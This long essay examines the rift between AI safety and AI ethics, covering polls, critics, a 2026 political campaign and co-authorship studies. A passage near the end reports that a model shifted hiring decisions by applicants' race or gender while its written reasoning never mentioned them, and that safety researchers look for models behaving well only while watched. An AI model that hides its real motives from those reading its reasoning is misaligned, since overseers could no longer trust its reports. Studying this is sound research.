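In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Neither poll asked about AI safety advocates or effective altruists, who are distinct from the AI companies, although some work for them.

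In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of respondents were concerned about human survival and 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have felt both. Several of those leaders have expressed the same fear, so a bad reputation evidently doesn't have to discredit a warning. For some people it may make the warning more alarming, since they don't want untrustworthy people building something so dangerous. Distrust of the companies might even help someone who has quit one in protest, though it could hurt safety researchers who stay.

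The closest thing to a measure of AI safety's reputation among experts comes from Field's survey, in which only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. The true figure may be higher, since people who respect safety work were probably more likely to answer his email. But the result suggests that most machine learning researchers who think the risks are overstated still don't regard the research as worthless.

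None of these surveys links people's opinion of safety advocates to the neglect of present harms. Such a link would be hard to ask the public about. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at Pew, told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, that her team wouldn't use a term like "algorithmic bias" in a survey of the general public. Up to about a fifth of respondents already answer "not sure" to some of Pew's questions about AI. Many people have presumably never heard of the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics, so they can't think less of anyone because of it.

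An experiment would avoid that problem. Researchers could show three groups the same warning about extinction from the same safety researcher, varying only whether she calls present harms trivial, calls them urgent or doesn't mention them. Participants would then say how likely they think the catastrophe is, how much they trust her, and whether they would sign a petition she supports. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments come closest, but they varied the headlines and asked about the risks, not about the person giving the warning. Until someone runs this experiment, the case that dismissing present harms makes the public trust safety researchers less rests on anecdotes like the objections to Hinton's interview, which came from people who already knew who Gebru was.

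## Who attacks AI safety, and for what reasons

The people who objected to Hinton's interview cared about the present harms he had ranked second. Many of those who attacked AI safety in the autumn of 2026 showed no interest in such harms, and some wanted less regulation of AI. Safety researchers need to establish which critics turned against them over the dismissal of present harms before they blame it for the opposition they face.

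One fairly good way to separate the critics is to ask whether they would relent if safety researchers took present harms more seriously. The answer has to be inferred from the reasons they give, and many have more than one. Gebru thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but she also thinks that the people who talk about it belong to a dangerous intellectual tradition. Better work on bias might satisfy her on the first point without changing her mind on the second.

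### Critics who object to neglect

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) criticizes AI safety with a parable about drones. The United States sidelines the engineers who study drone collisions with airliners and instead pays young graduates to study the chance that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The graduates live and party with the drone companies' employees, treat anyone who asks about the thumbs as a fool, and regard airliner collisions as a trivial irritation.

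The parable contains three complaints: that the feared catastrophe is absurd, that safety researchers are too friendly with the companies, and that people are getting hurt in the meantime. Only the last would disappear if safety researchers did more about present harms. But it is probably a large part of Greenwood's anger, since Greenwood goes on to list what Americans actually worry about, including jobs, data centres and scams, and asks why the best-funded safety organisations talk about something else. The parable is a weak argument against the risk itself, because nobody is spending billions of dollars to give dogs thumbs, whereas several companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

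AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountability in automated systems, is a more conciliatory critic. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that they take current, medium-term and long-term risks seriously, but they object to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence and artificial general intelligence receive. They argue that those who expect AI to save humanity and those who expect it to destroy humanity both overlook the question of who is responsible for what AI systems do.

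These critics would probably relent, at least in part, if safety researchers campaigned to make companies liable for the damage their products cause. That would do what Loi and colleagues ask for, even if the researchers' own motive was to prevent a catastrophe. Adding a paragraph on bias to a paper about rogue AI would be polite, but it would do nothing about responsibility.

### The TESCREAL argument

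In 2023 Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they consider a single tradition. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) lists them as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body. Extropians were 1990s optimists whose mailing list included Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Singularitarians look forward to an intelligence explosion, and cosmists want intelligent life to spread through the universe. Rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong.

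Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members, donors and assumptions, above all the hope that technology will produce beings superior to us. They trace this hope to twentieth-century eugenics. On their account, safety researchers in this tradition want superintelligence as much as the companies do, and differ only in wanting to be sure that it obeys. AI safety would then be the cautious wing of the industry's project, and its members would not notice because nearly everyone they know shares their assumptions.

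Torres (2026), *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, restated the case in October. It criticizes the new term "AI successionism", which refers to the view that AI should replace humanity and that we shouldn't try to stop it. Torres thinks the term makes it too easy for everyone else to escape criticism. Many people in the TESCREAL tradition reject replacement by machines but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species. They hope to become posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, and they want an aligned superintelligence because it could make this possible. Torres calls both positions pro-extinctionist.

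Some of the history is accurate and documented, including the Extropian list, the money from effective altruism and the movement of safety researchers into AI companies. The argument also explains why people who say that superintelligence might kill everyone so often go to work on building it, which puzzles outsiders.

But an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Whether a future AI system could escape human control doesn't depend on what the first people to warn about it thought of uploading their minds. Hinton and Bengio came to fear this through their careers in machine learning, and most of the many members of the public who share their fear have never heard of cosmism.

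Another reply is that the label covers people who want opposite things. Effective accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, started their movement as a rejection of effective altruist "doomers", as Mathur describes. Effective altruists also deny that they all think alike. One of them, Shanil Wijesinghe, told a reporter at a conference in October that theirs was "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Torres can answer that these people share a goal but disagree about how fast to reach it and which posthumans to create. That may be true of some of them. But if a label fits both a person who wants to ban superintelligence and a person who wants it next year, we can infer little from it about what either would do with power over AI policy.

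Most people would use "extinction" to mean the death of everyone, but Torres also uses it for a future in which our descendants have changed themselves so much that our biological species no longer exists. Someone could reasonably find that future repellent, particularly if a few technologists chose it for everybody else. But it is different from everyone being killed, and a reader who sees only the word "pro-extinctionist" can't tell which is meant.

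More attention to present harms would not satisfy Torres, who objects to the movement's goals. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult" that has already caused great harm. Safety researchers who do hope for a posthuman future could change their minds or argue for it in public, but those who never wanted one can only say so.

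Other critics focus on how the community has behaved. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, accuses the rationalists of having harboured abusive psychological experiments, race science and a fondness for autocracy, and argues that this history matters now that their alumni are asking the public to trust them about AI. The history does bear on trust, because someone who tolerated abuse in their own circle may be a poor judge of who should oversee a dangerous technology. A better record on algorithmic bias might partly answer the accusation of racism, if it came with an honest account of the past, but it wouldn't answer the accusation of abuse.

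### Ties to the AI companies

Some of the fiercest critics of effective altruism want to stop superintelligence and think the movement is in no position to help. In the AI Frontiers article *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should now take the lead.

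Some AI safety funders and effective altruists have financial or personal ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading proponent of effective altruism who also works at the company. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded safety work for years, holds a stake in Anthropic and said in September that he invests because he is terrified of AI, not for profit.

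Effective altruist causes may receive much more money. According to the magazine Compact, six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave away $1.25 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth from the company. Pirate Wires (2026) estimated in August that if OpenAI and Anthropic go public above their latest valuations, well over $100 billion could become available for philanthropy, about eighty times what the six grantmakers gave in 2025. Not all of it would go to effective altruist causes, and donors could take decades to spend it.

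If a safety group's grants come from people who made their fortunes at Anthropic, the money can influence its work even if no donor gives orders and nobody is corrupt. Research that helps Anthropic build safer models will look like a natural thing to fund, and a campaign to shut the company down will not, so such campaigns may get less money. Donors who sold their shares would no longer lose money when a government restricts the company, but friendships, marriages and the hope of a job could still create conflicts of interest.

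People inside the companies have nevertheless acted against their own financial interests. In July more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the White House to slow their companies down, and Coxon resigned in September. Pirate Wires sees the July statement as a warning that the signatories will use their coming wealth to act on their own. Williams fears roughly the opposite, that such people will use their wealth too gently.

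His other charge is that "handoverism", the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future, is mainstream among effective altruists. He makes it in Williams (2026), *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, posted on LessWrong on 5 December, the week after Amodei publicly rejected the idea. He cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handoverism. Her estimate is a poor substitute for a survey, and the answer would depend heavily on whether the question was about next year or the distant future.

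If Teslo's estimate is even roughly right, many safety researchers hold a view that would offend voters far more than indifference to biased software would. Williams, Torres and the Trump adviser who wrote a memo against effective altruism in September all accuse the movement of putting machines or posthumans ahead of ordinary people, though they agree on almost nothing else.

Greater concern for present harms would not satisfy Williams, who would want safety groups to take less of the industry's money and oppose handing over control. Many ethics researchers would also welcome more independence from the industry. Even that might not satisfy critics on the left who object to donors having such fortunes at all, since a donor who sells his shares and gives generously to victims of discrimination still decides alone where the money goes. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective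 Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build.

### Critics who doubt the danger

The psychologist Steven Pinker has doubted since at least 2018 that AI threatens humanity's existence. In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate with money at stake. Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast that includes a scenario in which AI exterminates humanity. Pinker declined in an open letter, saying competitive debates are a bad way to find the truth, and set out four arguments instead.

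Pinker's first objection was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power, on a scale that runs from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. He holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that his case needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence. He argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and eventually the models will pass us. As evidence that abilities go together, he cited studies that found a general factor behind different mental skills in rats, primates and birds. He added that the language models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts.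 He then reviewed Pinker's record, including a 2023 comment about chatbots, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By October 2026, Alexander wrote, a model inside OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids.

Alexander clearly makes the stronger argument about the progress of AI. Pinker's point about experiments is sounder than his point about progress, since a machine can't deduce the results of a drug trial by reasoning alone, but the need for experiments limits how fast a machine could learn and doesn't keep it below human level. Showing that machines will surpass us also establishes only the first half of the case for alarm, because someone who accepts it can still ask why they would want to take control.

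Pinker (2026) replied in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November. It opens with the scenario from *AI 2027*, in which an AI spends three months covering the prairies with factories, then releases biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. Pinker notes that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, and that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, then six weeks away. That last point is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, and 2027 must be the date of some earlier step.

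Neither man's argument depends on how safety researchers treat present harms. If they all started working on algorithmic bias, Pinker would have no more reason to expect machines to kill us. He might still complain less because he would hear less about extinction, since he distinguishes "AI safety" from "AI doom" and objects to the second.

There are many sceptics like him. In Field's survey of AI researchers, 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers who want to win them over need better evidence, and staying civil probably helps. Alexander told Pinker that his writing on the subject had been "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because duels are illegal. This is also dismissal, though of a sceptic rather than an ethicist, and it seems unlikely to change Pinker's mind.

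### The campaign of autumn 2026

The loudest hostility came from the political right, in the weeks after Coxon's resignation on 8 September. On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". Online, he called fears of AI a hoax and compared them to the investigation of his links with Russia and to his impeachments. The Pentagon-linked post that set "Americanism" against effective altruism appeared at about the same time. Mathur describes another post, or a second version of the same one, dated 16 September, with a picture of Trump raising his fist and a caption that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. By 17 September, Gold (2026) had reported in *Behind the Trump administration's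 pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration had cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that its author was a political adviser to Trump who doesn't work in the White House. He described effective altruism as a cultish fringe that had "built the AI-doom pipeline", and claimed that it puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". Some effective altruists worry about the suffering of farmed animals, including shrimp. The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds.

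The memo's complaint is that the movement neglects American citizens and their families. The British magazine spiked had made a similar complaint in February, when it published *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* (2026), which says that effective altruists ignore the needs of people alive today. The memo's reference to "the living" sounds like something an ethics researcher might write, but nothing suggests that its author wanted more research on racial bias in policing software.

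#### Ten thousand tweets

To find out who was behind the hostility, Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR (which measures what AI models can do), and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. None of these four is about neglecting present harms. All nine had been around for a long time, but they became much more common after Coxon resigned and Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

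The accounts included the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and three political groups that oppose AI regulation: Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Johnston also found active critics with no known links to the industry, and a few people on the left who dismiss safety fears as marketing. He concluded that people tied to the industry and to the White House had produced and amplified much of the criticism.

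His method supports part of that conclusion by showing that many people with a financial or political interest attacked AI safety at the same time. It can't show what share of all the hostility they produced, because he searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, and such a search is likely to find the largest and most professional ones. The timing doesn't prove coordination either. When a warning about AI spreads as widely as Coxon's did, people with opinions about AI will post more, including people who have never met. Posts defending AI safety probably increased over the same weeks too, but he doesn't compare the two.

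Copied wording would be better evidence of coordination, because people who reach the same opinion on their own seldom express it in the same way. Payments or instructions would also be better evidence. Johnston (2026) had reported something closer to this in January, in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. More than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar objections to a bill that would block exports of advanced chips to China.

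Johnston founded The Midas Project, a nonprofit that has campaigned since 2024 for AI companies to take more care, so he had reason to prefer an explanation in which his opponents are insincere. But he also writes that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI too, and that any powerful interest deserves suspicion.

His opponents give the opposite account. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative Stanford Review, alleges that effective altruists planned the public alarm through a network of political committees, charities and advocacy groups. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel makes a narrower claim in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He writes that Coxon had feared AI for years before he joined the companies, rather than being an ordinary programmer who became frightened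 by his own work, and that he had help from an experienced network when he chose his moment to speak. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems sincere.

If that is right, Coxon had no recent change of heart, and readers who gave his account extra weight because of one should no longer do so. This would not affect whether what he reported about the companies is true, and the same goes for Johnston's findings. A lobbyist with a bad motive can still be right that a bill is badly written.

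#### What these opponents want

The reasons officials gave for their hostility had little to do with present harms. Scribner reports that the administration thinks the worldview of AI safety would make America fall behind China. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds a fear that any slowdown could make the stock market fall sharply, and describes the attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before they turn into laws. Plans for political spending also suggest motives other than concern about present harms. Innovation Council Action, which has the blessing of the Trump adviser David Sacks, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 elections, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. The group doesn't have to name its donors. Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?*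 later found no record of direct spending on federal elections, so the plan may have been partly bluster.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". He seems to have been referring to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Surveillance is a central concern of AI ethics, so in this case taking a present harm seriously provoked the attack.

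Some critics on the right have moral rather than commercial reasons. Before September, Compact published an essay against effective altruism that rejects the idea that every sentient being in every place and time has an equal claim on us, and defends people's preference for those near to them. That is an old and serious position in moral philosophy. Shyam Sankar, an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, combined moral and commercial reasons. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) asks why anyone should value future generations as highly as their own children, and compares the people who warn about AI to Lenin's vanguard. If effective altruists gave more weight to strangers harmed by biased software, they would still be asking Sankar to put strangers first.

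The one thing that has moved the Trump administration on AI safety is a jump in the damage AI could do to American computers. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that "censorship and regulations" had gone on under the guise of national security. Less than a year later the renamed body was preparing to review new models, and the National Security Agency was using one of them to look for holes in Microsoft's software. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the change as something close to mild panic. The change did not depend on safety researchers making amends with AI ethicists.

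#### Replies from the accused

Effective altruists have mostly answered their critics mildly. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that their ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and that they could explain themselves better. He said that AI safety gets the most emphasis now, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years.

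Citing spending on health in poor countries is a good answer to the claim that effective altruists ignore people alive today, since most of the people malaria kills are small children. But it is useless as an answer to the White House memo, because it confirms the memo's first accusation, that the movement puts foreigners before citizens.

Anthropic has kept its distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term. Her brother Dario said in a statement that the company and the Trump administration wanted the same thing, and noted that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan. 404 Media called the statement grovelling. The memo names both Amodeis, which suggests that these efforts did not work for long.

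Others have defended the argument rather than the movement's image. Adelstein, a supporter of longtermism, told Fortune (2025), after Sacks had begun complaining of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", that the agreement of some wealthy people "isn't an argument against" a risk. He added that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which billionaires seldom mention. If Adelstein is right, Sacks was wrong to attribute the public's unease to rich donors who fear extinction.

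It is hard to say whether the campaign worked. Forlini suggests that it backfired, citing a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. But that figure seems to have been in the news by 16 September, when the campaign was only days old, so most of the interviews must have taken place before the campaign began. The campaigners may also care less about the average voter than about Republican politicians, who could suffer politically for backing laws against a danger their president has called a hoax.

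### What closer ties with AI ethics would do

Only the critics who object to the neglect of present harms would clearly relent if safety researchers took those harms more seriously. Gebru and Greenwood might relent in part. Torres, Williams, Pinker and Sacks object for reasons that this change wouldn't address. The critics it could win back are still worth having, because they include researchers, campaigners and journalists who know the subject and whom other journalists ask for a second opinion.

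The same change could strengthen the attack from the right. Opponents of regulation call AI safety woke mainly by association, and they have some basis for this. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists leaned left. The American right often calls efforts to reduce bias and misinformation in AI systems "censorship". If a safety group signed a joint statement on bias with well-known ethics researchers, its opponents could cite the statement itself instead of relying on association.

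Keeping away from AI ethics does little to protect safety advocates from critics who are determined to call them left-wing, though. Humans First, a safety organisation that recruited conservatives, was co-founded by a correspondent from Steve Bannon's *War Room*, and Bannon and Glenn Beck signed its founding document. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* still called it a "censorship vehicle" that the effective altruist left had built and disguised, and Sacks shared the accusation.

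The damage therefore depends on conservatives who haven't made up their minds. There are many of them, since 54% of Republicans thought in September that AI was developing too fast. They have no stake in the industry, and some might well be put off by a movement that sounded like the Democratic Party.

They are also unlikely to react the same way to every present harm. A parent in Texas can worry about a chatbot that encourages her son to kill himself, or a machine that takes her job, without changing her politics. Safety researchers could take up those harms with little risk of sounding partisan. But ethics researchers most resent the dismissal of the racial and sexual biases that Crawford and Gebru wrote about. If the safety movement campaigned on jobs and children but kept quiet about bias, they would have another reason to feel dismissed.

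## What is lost when the two communities work apart

Resentment between the two communities would do little harm if their researchers had nothing useful to tell each other. A research field is parochial when its members mainly work with and read one another, even though outsiders know things they need. Astronomers and dentists seldom write papers together, but that doesn't make either field parochial, because they have little to learn from each other's research. To show that AI safety and AI ethics are parochial, one has to show both that their researchers keep apart and that they would gain from each other's work.

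### Who writes papers with whom

The largest study of the separation is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, most of them general conferences on machine learning and language processing. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

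They classed a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list, and as pure ethics if all came from the ethics list. This gave 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They classed authors in the same way, by combining the scores of each author's papers. Then they took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written one together.

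Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl work on safety, and each pair has written a paper together, which makes three links. Dora, Emil and Fay work on ethics, and Emil has written one paper with Dora and another with Fay, which adds two. Carl and Dora have also written a paper together. Five of the six links join people from the same community, so homophily is 83%.

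Roytburg and Miller found almost the same figure, 83.1%, in the real network. It would have been about 50% if researchers had chosen co-authors without regard to community, since the two groups are of similar size.

They also report homophily of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because it is not an average of the two. In the invented network, four links involve a safety researcher and three of those stay within safety, which gives 75%. Three links involve an ethics researcher and two of those stay within ethics, which gives 67%. The link between Carl and Dora counts once in the overall figure, but it lowers both of the separate ones. The real figures fit this explanation. They imply about 2.8 links within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every link between the communities, so 4.9 out of every 5.9 links, or 83%, stay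 within a community.

### Why the gap is probably smaller than it looks

Roytburg and Miller can't be quite right that more than four in five collaborations are between people who focus exclusively on safety or ethics, because just over half of the authors in the network (2,328) are mixed, meaning they have used keywords from both lists. A pure safety author also can't have written a paper with a pure ethics author, because every keyword in their joint paper would have to be on both lists. Every link between the communities must therefore involve at least one mixed author whom Roytburg and Miller counted on one side, presumably the side whose keywords that author used more.

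Labelling people this way also creates some homophily by itself. Co-authors share at least one paper, and that paper helps determine both of their labels. For somebody with only two papers, it is half the evidence. Co-authors will therefore tend to get the same label even if neither cared about the other's field when deciding to work together.

Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random among the authors and measured homophily again to test whether their result could be due to chance. This doesn't correct for the effect of a shared paper on both co-authors' labels, because the shuffled labels don't depend on what anybody wrote. Some of the difference between 50% and 83% therefore comes from the method, and nobody knows how much. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors by the papers they wrote without each other.

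The keywords are also a rough guide to what researchers care about. "Interpretability", "explainability" and "testing" count as safety, while "transparency", "misinformation" and "copyright" count as ethics, so a paper on how to explain a refused loan to the applicant could easily count as safety. The lists probably separate engineers from social scientists about as well as they separate people who fear a catastrophe from people who study present harms. Many researchers on the safety side may never have thought much about extinction.

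Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields depends on very few people. They found that 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers pass through the best-connected 1% of authors, or about 46 people. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who hold the network together however it is divided. The same seems to be true within AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, an analysis of 200 safety papers by a group of social science PhD students, found that a small group of researchers with several affiliations held that network together.

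Roytburg and Miller then removed the 100 best-connected authors, and the share of chains passing through the top 1% fell from 58.0% to zero. The share also fell to zero in their randomised networks, so the drop gives no information about the divide, although they take it as a sign of extreme fragility.

The better evidence concerns how far apart researchers are. Two researchers are one link apart if they have written a paper together, and two links apart if they haven't but share a co-author. Of the pairs made up of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9% are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The divide affects distance more than it affects the concentration of chains, though the labels have the same flaw here.

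Even this gap is modest. Within five links, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers can reach each other, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers can. An ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given colleague in ethics. Within seven links, the difference between pairs from the same community and pairs from different ones could be due to chance. The two communities do keep apart, but they don't appear to be isolated from each other. Safety looks like one dense network, and ethics like several smaller, scattered groups.

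### The problems they share

The separation between the fields matters only where they have something to offer each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who counted hostile and friendly papers and found that the fields rarely discuss each other, also classified the same 3,555 papers by subject. They made detailed lists of the risks and remedies in each field, and one of them then assigned each paper up to three categories based on its title and abstract.

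Much of the two communities' work is distinct. Only ethics researchers wrote much about racial disparities, facial recognition, algorithmic management of workers, or people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Only safety researchers wrote much about outsiders tampering with the reward signals that AI agents learn from, or about agents that collude or improve themselves. But researchers in both fields also work on several of the same problems, though they ask different questions about them.

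| Shared problem | Typical question in AI ethics | Typical question in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Can someone whom a system turned down get an explanation she can act on? | Can developers tell what a model is computing, and intervene? |
| Benchmarks | Does the test reveal unfair outcomes? | Does the test reveal dangerous abilities or unreliable behaviour? |
| Governance | Who is liable when a system hurts somebody? | Does the system stay reliable from development through use? |
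| Learning human values | Whose values should a system follow when people disagree? | How can a system learn what people want and keep to it? |
| Models anyone can download | Who is accountable for what people do with them? | How might somebody misuse them? |

Even among papers that hardly discuss the other field, 28% of the categories assigned to safety papers came from the ethics lists, and 17% of those assigned to ethics papers came from the safety lists. Nobody checked these assignments independently, and two papers can belong to the same category without being useful to each other. Still, the overlap is too large to dismiss as the two fields happening to use the same words.

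Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the most striking overlap in research on learning human values. Safety researchers have developed ways to train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Because people disagree, the result depends on whose judgements are used. Ethics researchers have studied how to find out what different groups value and whether one model can treat all those values fairly. If safety researchers ignore that work, they may build a model that faithfully follows the preferences of a few hundred contractors. Ethics researchers also need the safety work, because without it they may have no way to make a model respect the values they identify.

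The two fields already engage with each other over values, but hardly ever over engineering. Research on modelling people's preferences appears in 25% of the papers that try to bridge the fields and 38% of those that confront the other side, but in only about 10% of the rest. About 20% of the papers that keep to their own field deal with making models robust, for instance against deliberate attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers do. So if something is lost when the fields work apart, technical research is a good place to look for it.

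### Race and gender in a hiring model

Employers increasingly use language models to screen job applicants. Researchers tested such models with pairs of résumés that differed only in a name suggesting the applicant's race or gender. In 2023, two teams found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed nearly all the bias.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, made the test more realistic by adding a real company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The bias came back despite the instruction against bias, and the rates at which the models recommended an interview differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, so an auditor looking only for the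 opposite bias would have missed it.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent the text it has read. Safety researchers study activations in the hope of detecting a dangerous model even if it behaves well while people are watching. They have found that a model often represents a concept as a direction, and that activations lie further along that direction the more the concept applies.

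To find the direction for race, Karvonen and Marks gave the model many simple invented scenarios, some about white people and some about Black people. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. Next, they calculated the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the model read a real résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint and left everything else alone. If *v* is the original activation, *u* the direction (with a length of one) and *b* the position of the midpoint, the new activation is

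*v′* = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

The term *v·u* measures how far along the direction the activation lies. If white applicants averaged 2 and Black applicants averaged 6, the midpoint would be 4, and the formula would set every applicant's value to 4. The model could then no longer use that direction to distinguish Black applicants from white applicants. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender.

The bias fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. The method worked even when the researchers removed the names and the model could infer race only from membership of a college's alumni network, a clue they had not used to find the direction. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

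The experiment was useful to safety researchers too. Many of them hope to catch a misbehaving model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had changed its decision when they changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Fairness researchers asked almost the same question in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, which tested five models for eleven kinds of bias and found that the bias in a model's reasoning was only loosely related to the bias in its answers. Hiring gives safety researchers a real situation in which a model might hide its motives, which they usually have to invent.

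The experiment covered only models from 2024 and 2025, two races and two genders, and Karvonen and Marks didn't check whether retraining the models would have worked as well. They could also edit only models whose inner workings are public. An outside auditor couldn't do the same to a company's private model without the company's help. Ethics researchers have studied this question of accountability for years.

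The idea behind the method came from research on bias. As Karvonen and Marks explain, earlier researchers had worked out how to remove protected attributes from a model's representations. Others later used related techniques to make models more honest, or to stop them refusing requests. Karvonen and Marks then applied the idea to discrimination again. One of them works at Anthropic, and the other had a grant from Open Philanthropy. The idea had moved between the fields twice, apparently because researchers read each other's papers.

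The case is therefore good evidence that each field has something the other needs, but weaker evidence that their separation delayed anything. One of the two reassuring 2023 studies came from Anthropic, so a lack of contact with safety researchers can't explain why its test was too simple.

### A check that came late

Research on sparse autoencoders is a clearer example of delay. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that breaks a model's activations into features, each of which should correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a legal term or an angry tone. Safety researchers put great effort into the technique. They often judged it by having a language model describe each feature, then measuring how well the description predicted when the feature would be active.

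Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a check that other researchers had proposed years earlier for methods of explaining AI decisions. They ran an interpretability technique on models whose internal settings they had replaced with random numbers, then scored the features it found. Such a model has learned nothing, so a good measure should give its features much lower scores than those of a trained model. In many cases the scores were about as high.

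Sparse autoencoders may still find something real in trained models. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models mostly responded to single words or fragments of words, while those from trained models became more abstract in the later layers. But the usual scores didn't reflect this difference. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly random autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

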